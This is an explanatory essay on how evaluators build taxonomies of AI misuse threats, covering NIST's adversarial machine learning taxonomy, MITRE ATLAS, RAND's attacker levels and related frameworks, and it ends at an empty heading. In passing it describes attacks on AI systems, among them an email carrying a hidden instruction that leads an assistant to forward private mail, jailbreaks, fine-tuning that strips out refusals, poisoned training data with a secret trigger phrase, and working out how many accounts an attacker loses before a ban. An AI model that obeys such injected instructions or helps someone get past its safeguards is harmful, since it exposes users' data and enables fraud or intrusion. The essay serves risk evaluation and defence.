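# Taxonomies of AI misuse threats built without a record of past incidents

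## What threat taxonomies are and why evaluators need them

A threat taxonomy classifies the ways people might use a technology to do harm. In AI, its main users are evaluators, the company teams, government institutes and contractors that test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) for dangerous uses. They test whether a system would help someone misuse it, for example to run a fraud, break into a network or make a weapon. Misuse means that a person or group sets out to cause harm with the system, so it excludes accidents and unintended failures. A general-purpose system has a practically endless range of possible misuses and testing is slow, so evaluators have to choose what to test for.

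In most safety fields, that choice starts from a record of past incidents. Aviation regulators have crash reports, and network defenders have ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE compiles from observed attacks. The gravest misuses of AI have few past cases or none, so evaluators have to work out at least part of the list of threats by reasoning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that taxonomies of AI risk are multiplying, but that most organisations still do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

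### From a scenario to a test

A threat scenario describes how a particular actor could carry out an attack that leads to a particular harm. It belongs to a broader threat model, the set of assumptions about actors, means, targets and defences that the testing relies on. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) lays out the steps from a threat model to a finished test. In its example, a decision maker, such as an official, must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system and fears that it would let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

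That fear is still too broad to test. The official narrows it to the coming year, to one jurisdiction and to insiders, developers who already work at the sites in question. Insiders can program and know the site, so there is little point in testing whether the system can teach programming or research a target from outside. They would struggle with lateral movement, which means getting from the one machine they control to more important machines on the same network, so that is the capability to test. Finally, the official sets a threshold, the level of performance at which they would act. In this case, the threshold is code that moves through the network and that standard security products would probably miss. If the official had worried about outsiders, research on the target would also have been worth testing.

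Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to look for capabilities that remove an attacker's bottleneck, ease the hardest part of the work or let the attacker scale up. They also want experts to agree on the threshold before anyone sees a result, because a dispute at the design stage is far less disruptive than one during the final assessment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind define a capability threshold as the level at which access to the model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Such an increase is usually called uplift, and a model that only repeats what a search engine already offers provides very little of it.

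Where records of past incidents exist, evaluators can use them to find the hardest step in an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical attack chains. They then used breach investigations and experts' cost estimates to find the stages that cost attackers most. The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 challenges, but that score is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. A more lasting finding is that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping a foothold in a network after breaking in). Evaluators can see such a gap only by comparing the tests with a list of attack stages.

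Evaluators who don't state the scenario they are testing can measure the wrong thing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving up passwords or money. Several studies had shown that language models write good phishing emails. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and a separate industry count fell sharply when a provider of free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably never what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of fluent prose rewards the opposite of what scammers want. The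 evidence for their inference is only suggestive, because criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the tools, as they acknowledge, and complaint counts would not show whether each email had become more profitable.

A test of software skills can mislead in the same way. Gekker and colleagues imagine evaluators asking a model to find a flaw in a piece of code. The model may remember the flaw if it appeared in the training data, or look it up if it has internet access. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup but makes the test unlike a real attack, since real attackers are online. The importance of these problems depends on whether the scenario involves someone using known flaws or discovering new ones.

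### The dimensions of a scenario

Evaluators sort scenarios by dimensions, which are single properties such as the target. Six dimensions recur in the literature on AI misuse: attack type, target, access, lifecycle phase, attacker capability and defender capability. Lifecycle phase has two rows in the table below because the term has two meanings. The example is a romance scam, a variant of a fraud that Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention. A small gang uses a commercial chatbot to keep up weeks of affectionate conversation with dozens of retired people at once, then steers them towards a fake investment site.

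| Dimension | What it records | The romance scam |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type | The kind of harmful act and its method | Financial fraud by social engineering (tricking people rather than machines) |
| Target | Who or what the attack is aimed at | Private individuals with savings |
| Access | What the attacker can do with the AI system | Send messages through a paid account; no hold on the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model |
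| Lifecycle phase, model | The stage of the system's existence at which the attacker makes contact with it | Use, after release |
| Lifecycle phase, attack | The stage of the attack at which the AI helps | Building trust, after first contact and before payment |
| Attacker capability | Skill, money, people and time | Practised liars with little technical skill and a small budget |
| Defender capability | How well the target, the developer or society can prevent, detect or absorb the attack | The developer can close accounts and banks can hold transfers; the victims can do little |

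A taxonomy with a single column for "phase" has to specify whether it refers to the model lifecycle or the attack lifecycle. The model lifecycle runs from data collection through training and release to use. The attack lifecycle runs from preparation to harm. Its best-known version for computer intrusions is Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, whose seven stages begin with reconnaissance and end with "actions on objectives". A scam that uses a released model comes late in the model lifecycle but midway through the attack lifecycle. Someone who slips corrupted text into a training set acts at the start of the model lifecycle, while still preparing the attack.

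Changing one value often changes others. If the gang downloads a model with open weights and runs it on its own computers, access changes, and so does defender capability, because the developer no longer has accounts to close. The coding also shapes the test, since an evaluator with this table would measure sustained deception across many parallel conversations rather than the quality of a single email. If the gang's main difficulty is moving the money afterwards, even a perfect score would indicate only modest uplift.

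### Why a missing scenario matters

The standard account of what a list of scenarios is for comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who drew many of their examples from nuclear power. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set:

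R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) objects to the common definition of risk as probability *times* consequence, because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. The paper prefers "probability *and* consequence", and plots this as a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level.

An omitted scenario adds nothing to the estimated total loss or to the curve showing the chance of losses above a given size, however bad the scenario is. In an invented example, an evaluator lists a fraud with a 50% yearly chance of a $2 million loss and a network intrusion with a 10% chance of a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $3 million a year, and nothing in the two entries shows that a scenario is missing. Adding an overlooked scenario with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion loss raises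 the expected loss to $13 million. The estimated chance of losing a billion dollars or more rises from zero to one in a thousand.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the large American nuclear risk analysis of 1975, objected that any list of scenarios is finite, so they would always worry about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by proposing an extra category, "other", with its own probability. Analysts can estimate that probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. This is useful evidence for nuclear plants, which have many reactor-years behind them, but it is much weaker for frontier AI. If some unforeseen type of attack struck at random once a decade on average, the probability of seeing none in three years would still be about 74%. Those three years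 would also be a record of weaker systems than the one now under test.

Some developers nevertheless promise to show that their threat models are complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which a company commits to making a compelling case that no threat model outside its testing carries substantial risk. The assessment gives the framework 25% for the precision of its risk modelling method, partly because the framework does not explain how the company would make that case.

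### Two routes to a taxonomy

The most explicit general method for building a taxonomy comes from research on information systems. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and classed 24 of them as intuitive, meaning essentially ad hoc. They define a taxonomy strictly, as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics that are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The romance scam may break this rule, since it harms the victims and may also harm their banks. The number of combinations also grows quickly. The seven rows above, with only three possible values each, would give 3⁷ = 2,187 cells.

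People building a taxonomy first decide its purpose, which should determine every characteristic they use to classify objects. They can then start from cases, collecting objects, noting what distinguishes them and grouping those features into dimensions. For threats, this produces an incident-based taxonomy such as ATT&CK. Or they can start from concepts, deriving the dimensions by reasoning and then looking for objects that fit, which produces a first-principles taxonomy. Nickerson and colleagues recommend the first approach to people who have plenty of data but little understanding of the domain, and the second to those who understand the domain well but have little data. People who have neither should study the domain further before classifying anything. Builders may switch approaches from one pass to the next.

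The builders stop when the taxonomy meets two sets of ending conditions. The objective conditions are that they have examined all the objects or a representative sample, they added, merged or split nothing in the last pass, there are no duplicates, and every characteristic has at least one object under it. The subjective conditions are that the taxonomy is concise, robust enough to tell objects apart, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

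Nickerson and colleagues demonstrated the method on mobile phone applications, which anyone can examine. Threats without precedents are harder to classify because nobody can draw a representative sample of attacks that have not happened, and the rule against empty characteristics, read literally, would remove the categories that worry evaluators most. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) relaxes that rule by letting builders keep an empty characteristic if they reached it by reasoning and label it as empty. Evaluators can also fill an empty characteristic with imagined scenarios, but this makes the rule rather too easy to satisfy, because the people who invented the category can always invent a scenario to put in it.

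### What "no incident data" can mean

An empty category can mean any of three things, and they call for different work.

An attack in a taxonomy may never have happened, with or without AI. For example, as far as anyone knows, nobody has started a pandemic with an engineered pathogen. In such cases, evaluators have only reasoning, experiments on parts of the problem, and the judgement of specialists.

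The attack may have happened many times without AI. Romance scams, for example, are far older than chatbots, so evaluators can count victims and add up losses, and need only estimate the uplift from AI. This makes the threat much easier to assess, though perhaps only temporarily. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect attacks made without frontier models to become hard to identify as AI spreads into ordinary operations. Evaluators would then lose their baseline and could measure uplift only through trials with recruited participants.

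It is also possible that the attack did happen with AI, but nobody recorded AI's role. Jackson and colleagues point out that the public portals that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. Better reporting and investigation would address this gap, and more theorising would not help. But all three situations look alike from the outside.

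Jackson and colleagues sort the available evidence into three kinds: experimental, historical and expert. Experimental evidence comes from benchmarks and simulations. It can show that a capability exists, but not how often people would use it or with what effect, and it is less informative when models reach the top of a benchmark's scale or detect that they are being tested. Historical evidence comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which are selective, often coarse, and vague about how much of an attack the AI carried out. Expert judgement can cover cases with no record at all, but it is slow and expensive to collect and open to bias. Experts also need some data to calibrate their estimates, so the estimates are weakest where data is scarce, which is where evaluators most need them. Jackson and colleagues would like to combine all three kinds but consider how to do so an open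 question.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, arrange much the same material as a sequence of questions about a system X and a malicious use Y. Someone must first choose Y. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking specialists, studying past misuse of related technologies, reading existing taxonomies, considering policymakers' concerns and modelling threats to high-risk systems. They concede that the questions that follow are limited by which malicious uses people think of at this stage.

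Evaluators first test plausibility, or whether X can do Y at all, even once. They usually do this by red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. One success is enough to show plausibility, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt or an added tool might have drawn out an ability that the testers missed. Evaluators next measure performance, or how well X does Y compared with other methods, including human effort. For the romance scam, they might run an experiment on how many conversations a gang could sustain with and without the chatbot. In the final stage, observed use, they examine whether people do Y with X in practice, using evidence from developers' monitoring, journalists' investigations and incident databases.

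Malicious users hide what they do, so evidence of observed use is always skewed towards those who get caught. It also arrives only after release. For scams, a developer can release the model, monitor its use, correct problems and use the findings in the next round of testing. That is too dangerous when an attack might kill thousands of people, so the developer has to decide before release, based only on how plausible the attack is and how well the model performs in tests.

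## Classifying attacks by lifecycle phase and access: the NIST taxonomy

Before releasing an AI system, a developer has to make assumptions about how much access attackers will have to it. Some will only be able to type messages to it, while others may have the whole model on their own machines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that sorts attacks partly by this access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn statistical patterns from data, and leaves ordinary break-ins to older cybersecurity taxonomies.

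The NIST taxonomy draws on a literature review, conversations with specialists and its authors' own research. Most of its cases are therefore attacks that researchers published, and few are investigated crimes. The authors selected the most widely studied and currently effective attacks and do not claim to cover every attack in the field, which produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

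### How NIST sorts an attack

The taxonomy separates predictive systems, which label or score things, from generative ones, which produce text, images and other content. It then classifies each attack by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The stage of learning refers to the model's lifecycle, either training or deployment, and not to the stages of a cyberattack. For example, developers often gather training data from a published list of web addresses. Someone who buys a domain on that list can replace its pages with corrupted text. This is a training-time attack, although the damage appears only when people use the finished model.

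NIST's classification of attackers' goals starts with three violations familiar from computer security: loss of availability, integrity and privacy. Suppose someone's AI assistant reads their email, and a stranger sends them a message containing a hidden instruction to forward private correspondence. The assistant may obey, because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an indirect prompt injection, and the attacker's goal here is to compromise privacy.

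NIST uses "capability" to mean something the attacker controls, which makes it closer to access than to skill. Attackers of generative systems may control training data, the queries sent to the model, outside resources that the model reads, or the model itself. The stranger in the example controls one email and needs no account with the assistant's provider. The taxonomy has no dimensions for skill, money or time.

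An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from white-box, where they know everything about it, to black-box, where they know almost nothing, with gray-box cases in between. Someone who wants to get past a commercial chatbot's restrictions may know nothing about its internals, but they can develop a trick on a downloadable model that they can inspect in full, then try it on the chatbot, where it sometimes works. Researchers also study white-box attacks that few real attackers could carry out, because these show how a system holds up in the worst case.

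### Misuse as a fourth goal

Most of these attacks harm the system's owner or one of its users, such as the person whose mail leaks. Misuse usually harms someone else. If a fraudster gets a chatbot to write a script for deceiving pensioners, the fraud harms the pensioners without damaging the chatbot.

The 2025 edition covers this with a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which applies only to generative systems. It means deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a system's use. The standard example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

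This definition covers how the attacker gets past the restriction but not what happens afterward. Vassilev and colleagues chose this scope deliberately. Because the same tricks tend to work on different models and for different kinds of misuse, the researchers could classify them without saying what the output was for. That suits an engineer hardening a chatbot but gives little help to an evaluator choosing what to test, since a romance scam and the design of a pathogen fall under the same heading.

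The NIST taxonomy has no category for misuse that doesn't circumvent a restriction, either because the model has none or because the request is too ordinary to trigger one. Much of a romance scam would fall outside the taxonomy for the second reason, since a scammer's affectionate message to a lonely person looks like anyone else's.

The index covers even less, listing only prompt injection under misuse, although the text also describes attackers who fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) to remove its refusals. The first page of Vassilev and colleagues' index contains an acknowledged, unspecified error, but the misuse entry is on the second page.

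Stage, capabilities and knowledge still apply to misuse, because they describe the attacker's relation to the AI system, whoever the victim is. Stage is the least useful of the three because most misuse happens after release, though an attacker could corrupt training data so that a secret phrase later disables the model's restrictions. An evaluator must replace the fourth property, the attacker's goal, with attack type and target, and add the attacker's and defender's resources from outside the taxonomy.

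### Access as a spectrum

NIST's access categories are too broad for testing misuse. "Model control" includes both people who use a developer's fine-tuning service and people who have downloaded a model's weights. The fine-tuning service runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can screen the training examples and close the account, but it can't control what people do with weights they have downloaded.

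The difference matters because only some safeguards are built into the model, such as refusal training and the removal of dangerous material from the training data. The developer runs the others around the model, including filters on inputs and outputs, usage logs, identity checks, query limits and bans. Attackers who have the weights can run the model without these outer safeguards and can train away its refusals. Filtering the training data may work better against them because the model never learned the dangerous material, but they can try to teach it that material with their own data. Vassilev and colleagues add that filtering training data can weaken a model's general performance and its ability to recognise harmful content.

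| Access | Safeguards that remain | Can the developer reverse it? | What the evaluator should switch off or allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | All of them | Yes, by closing accounts or withdrawing the model, though answers already given stay out | Leave safeguards on; allow jailbreaks and several accounts |
| Programming interface | All of them, including limits on queries and output settings | Yes, by revoking the access key | Leave safeguards on; allow scripts that retry automatically and vary the settings |
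| Fine-tuning service | Screening of training examples, filters and monitoring; refusals may weaken | Yes, by deleting the tuned model, if it never left the developer's servers | Leave screening on; allow training examples written to slip past it |
| Tool-using agent | Those of the hosted model, plus permissions on its tools | Access can end, but actions already taken may be permanent | Leave permissions as shipped; allow web access, running code, memory and long tasks |
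| Downloadable weights | Only what training left in the model | No, because copies persist | Switch off all filters and train refusals away; allow any tools |
| Stolen weights | The same, or fewer if the thief takes a version without safety training | No, and the developer may not notice the theft | As for downloadable weights, but test internal versions before release and assume the thief can pay for hardware |

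The rows are not strictly ordered. An agent gives its user more reach than a fine-tuning service but less control over the model, and anyone with downloaded weights can build an agent around them. The likelihood of the last row depends on the thief's skill and resources, which need a separate scale.

The access levels also overlap. Attacks found on open models can work on closed ones, so an evaluator testing a chat interface should let the testers practice on a downloadable model. Vassilev and colleagues also describe work by Nicholas Carlini and others that used only queries to recover one layer of closed commercial language models, which is far from a working copy.

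It makes sense to test a hosted system first with its safeguards off. If the model cannot do the harmful task even then, the quality of the safeguards matters much less. If it can, a second round with the safeguards on shows how much of that ability an attacker could use. A developer who releases the weights cannot rely on the second round, and cannot take the model back if it proves more capable than the first round showed. The first round therefore has to leave a margin for better tools and further training that outsiders may add later.

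### One scenario at two levels of access

Gekker and colleagues' example of an insider, a developer who wants help with lateral movement, shows how much this changes. The table codes the scenario twice, first with the insider using a hosted coding agent that refuses such requests, then with the insider running a downloaded model.

| | Paid account with a hosted agent | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
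| Stage of learning | Deployment | Deployment, after retraining by the attacker |
| Goal | Misuse enablement | Misuse enablement |
| Capability, in NIST's sense | Query access | Model control |
| Knowledge | Black-box | White-box |
| Way past the restrictions | Jailbreak | Fine-tuning that removes refusals |
| What limits the attacker | Refusals, monitoring and bans | Hardware, and how good the model is |

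The threshold for the model's code stays the same, but with the hosted agent the evaluator also has to measure how long the insider can keep using it before the provider stops them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each request has a 10% chance of getting a useful answer and a 20% chance of getting the account closed. Otherwise the agent refuses and the insider tries again. The chance of getting a useful answer before the account is closed is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one in three. If the intrusion takes four useful answers, the chance of getting all four from a single account is (1/3)⁴, about 1.2%.

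An insider who can keep opening accounts and who saves the earlier answers will eventually succeed, losing eight accounts on average. So the result depends heavily on how hard it is to open another account, which no test of the model alone can measure.

With downloaded weights, that calculation is unnecessary. The evaluator removes the model's refusals, allows as many attempts as the hardware permits and checks whether the code meets the threshold. The insider may not know how to retrain a model, but the evaluator should not count on this, because only one other person needs to publish a version without the refusals.

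### MITRE ATLAS and the evidence behind its entries

Unlike NIST's taxonomy, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems grades techniques by whether anyone has used them in a real attack. ATLAS borrows its structure from MITRE's earlier ATT&CK catalogue, which is organised into tactics (what an attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (ways of achieving it). According to MITRE (2021), ATLAS launched with 13 case studies and 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. The other two concern gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

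MITRE ATLAS has grown quickly. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, with contributions from companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS includes techniques that only researchers have carried out. Since September 2025, its data has distinguished these from techniques used in real incidents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. One incident is enough for the top grade, so the grade does not show how often a technique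 is used.

The case studies also mix exercises with real incidents, although CyberDefenders describes them all as real attacks on real systems. The guide's first example is an exercise from 2020, in which Microsoft's own red team targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have denied. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, was involved in a real incident in 2016. Users fed it coordinated abuse, it learned from them, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The 57 documented cases therefore include fewer than 57 real incidents.

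Like NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS treats the AI system as the target. Attacks that use AI as a tool against someone else belong in ATT&CK. For the October release, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. An evaluator interested in misuse has to consult both catalogues.

Demonstrations can replace incidents as evidence for some parts of an attack better than for others. They are nearly as good as incidents for the part where the attacker interacts directly with the AI system. A tester who jailbreaks a model through an ordinary account has done just what a criminal would do, so waiting for a criminal to do it would add little evidence.

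Further along, demonstrations are a weaker substitute for incident records, because they cannot show whether anyone wants to carry out the attack or whether an easier method would work. Researchers also have their own reasons for choosing what to demonstrate, including novelty. Vassilev and colleagues cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and others, in support of securing the whole system, including its software, networks and storage. The title refers to the mathematics behind many published attacks. Researchers also cannot demonstrate the final step of the gravest misuses, since nobody can ethically release a pathogen to find out whether it spreads.

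Failed demonstrations are even harder to interpret. Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. A team that searches for a jailbreak and finds none has learned roughly how much effort the search takes, but can say little about whether an attacker willing to put in ten times as much would succeed.

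## Grading attackers and defenders: RAND's levels and a six-attribute alternative

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, grades attackers by their skill and resources, which NIST's taxonomy leaves out. It sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and gives AI developers five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. The study covers only the theft or copying of frontier models' weights. It excludes models whose weights anyone can download, as well as misuse through an ordinary account.

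### Five levels of attacker

The levels grade operations, so the same attacker can appear at more than one level. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable, and many such groups reach OC3 when they concentrate on a target. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only their few top priorities reach OC5. The figures in each definition are rough upper limits.

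| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to the organisation | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
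| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | Top priorities of the most capable states |

The OC4 budget of $100,000 per person for a year's work looks small because it covers only the operation. RAND warns against judging what a state can do by the full cost of developing an attack, since states reuse their tools many times.

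On a single scale, each level has to include everything the levels below it can do, and insiders don't fit this well. An employee who works with the weights may have little money and no hacking skill, yet RAND puts them in OC3 with the crime syndicates. RAND says defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap, so at OC3 the scale measures how much the defender must invest.

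### Where the attack vectors come from

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They used the interviews and the literature to compile 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover.

They then looked for evidence that someone had used each vector successfully in the real world. They could also include a vector without such evidence if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had been used in secret. The first exception added several attacks specific to AI, and the second added a few advanced methods that some states use.

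According to RAND, attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors in practice, but the search covered attacks on digital systems in general. At the time, RAND knew of one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently. Most of the catalogue's incident record therefore comes from ordinary computer security. That seems reasonable for bribery or stolen passwords, because weights are files on servers and people have stolen many such files. It works less well for attacks such as rebuilding a model from its answers. The experts agreed mainly that nobody could be very certain about the AI-specific vectors.

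The experts also estimated how likely a single operation at each level would be to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. "Success" only means getting closer to the weights, since a real theft would usually combine several vectors. A few rows show the range:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
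|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a chosen candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. The researchers collected first estimates, showed the experts tentative scores, asked for objections and then held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion.

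The researchers set aside an expert's view only when evidence directly contradicted it, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. This rule probably pushed some scores up, because a single case can show that an attack is feasible, while it is much harder to find a case showing that one is infeasible. RAND worries more about scores that are too low. Many of the national security experts said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about, so a count of known cases would make states look weaker than they are.

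The experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3. The scale depends most on their judgement at these two levels, because those attackers' operations leave the fewest public records.

### Matching defences to attackers

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, so SL3 is the security a developer needs against OC3 attackers. RAND claims less for the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations.

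The researchers first placed defences against each vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. Defences against social engineering therefore start at SL1, and those against planted job candidates at SL4. Across all 38 vectors, this rule introduces defences against ten vectors at SL1, five more at SL2, 14 at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. The researchers then adjusted the levels with the experts, partly to make sure that one failed defence would not expose the weights.

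The big step at SL3 is partly due to the mixture of attackers in OC3. Each score describes whichever actor in the level is best at that attack, which may be an insider in one row and a hacking group in the next. A developer who prepares for the whole column is covered against both, but an evaluator who simulates one attacker with all the OC3 scores is combining abilities that no single actor in the level has.

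The cut-off can also hide a real threat. A vector with a 10% chance of success scores 1, so the rule treats it as infeasible, but seven independent attempts at 10% are more likely than not to include a success. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success, but its scores don't account for this. The size of the increase depends on why attempts fail. If the target lacks the flaw that the attack exploits, more attempts by amateurs won't help.

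The levels have since been easier to reuse than the catalogue. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply them to the theft of know-how, such as a new training method. They kept the five attacker levels unchanged but revised the list of vectors, because a spy can steal an idea by overhearing a conversation or glancing at a screen. Their list has 44 vectors, including six added specifically for know-how, and they say it is not exhaustive.

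### How developers describe attackers

Others have also used the levels, including the designers of some cyberattack scenarios. Google DeepMind uses OC3 as a reference point in its safety policy when it argues that the people who would gain most from AI help with weapons of mass destruction probably could not steal the weights. Most developers, though, describe attackers in their own words.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects those words from the safety policies of twelve frontier AI developers as of April 2026. The survey covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

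The fullest description is in the 2024 policy of Magic, a company that builds coding models. It describes someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who, after spending three months and $1 million on computing, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could design a test around that description. Microsoft's policy refers to a "low-skilled actor" in its cyber section but doesn't describe that person's abilities. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either domain. Anthropic's policy describes several attackers who might seek weapons of mass destruction but none who might carry out cyberattacks.

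Similar skill labels in different policies may refer to different people. In the sections on weapons, Microsoft gives "STEM education" as an example of medium skill, Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background, and OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant background a novice. A biology graduate could therefore be a novice at OpenAI and medium-skilled at Microsoft. If both companies reported that their models gave little help to novices, they could mean different groups of people.

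Zhang also points out that the developers with the fullest descriptions of attackers mostly keep their weights closed. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions, although they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

### Six attributes in place of one scale

Zhang proposes instead to describe each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers, before testing begins. This follows the pre-analysis plans used in medicine and economics, in which researchers commit to a method before they see any results. Zhang drew heavily on RAND's definitions, including for the attributes of organisation, money and time. The other attributes came from work on biological weapons and deterrence and from Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain.

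| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in what models can do | The skill levels in STIX, a standard format for sharing cyber threat intelligence |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field | Theories of how people acquire skill and hands-on knowledge |
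| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | A study of 254 cases from a terrorism database |
| Operational infrastructure (four tiers) | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities | A model of cyber intrusions that separates owned from borrowed infrastructure |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | What past attackers spent |
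| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Terrorists' planning times and hackers' time inside networks |

Technical sophistication means skill with AI, which Zhang separates from knowledge of biology, hacking or whatever else the attack requires. Attackers in the middle tiers differ in which safeguards they can escape, since someone in the second tier can run a model on their own machines and someone in the fourth can alter its weights.

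The tiers for money are the best supported. Zhang draws on a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. These records give some idea of how common each tier is, which RAND's levels don't. But they describe attackers who had no AI, and plots that somebody discovered. The top tier is based on very few cases, and Zhang calls it preliminary.

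The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. It comes from a set of 1,360 American terrorism cases, only 272 of which recorded how long the planning took, and a report on cyber intrusions in which attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before being detected. Zhang treats both figures as rough proxies because planning an attack and hiding inside a network are different activities. The two shortest tiers, up to a day and up to a week, also reflect a judgement that AI may speed attackers up.

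Both schemes therefore still rely on incident data. They draw on records of earlier attackers and assume that people who misuse frontier AI will resemble them in the ways that matter. That assumption is easier to defend for attackers' money than for their skill, because AI may change how much skill an attack needs.

### Does the taxonomy pass its own test?

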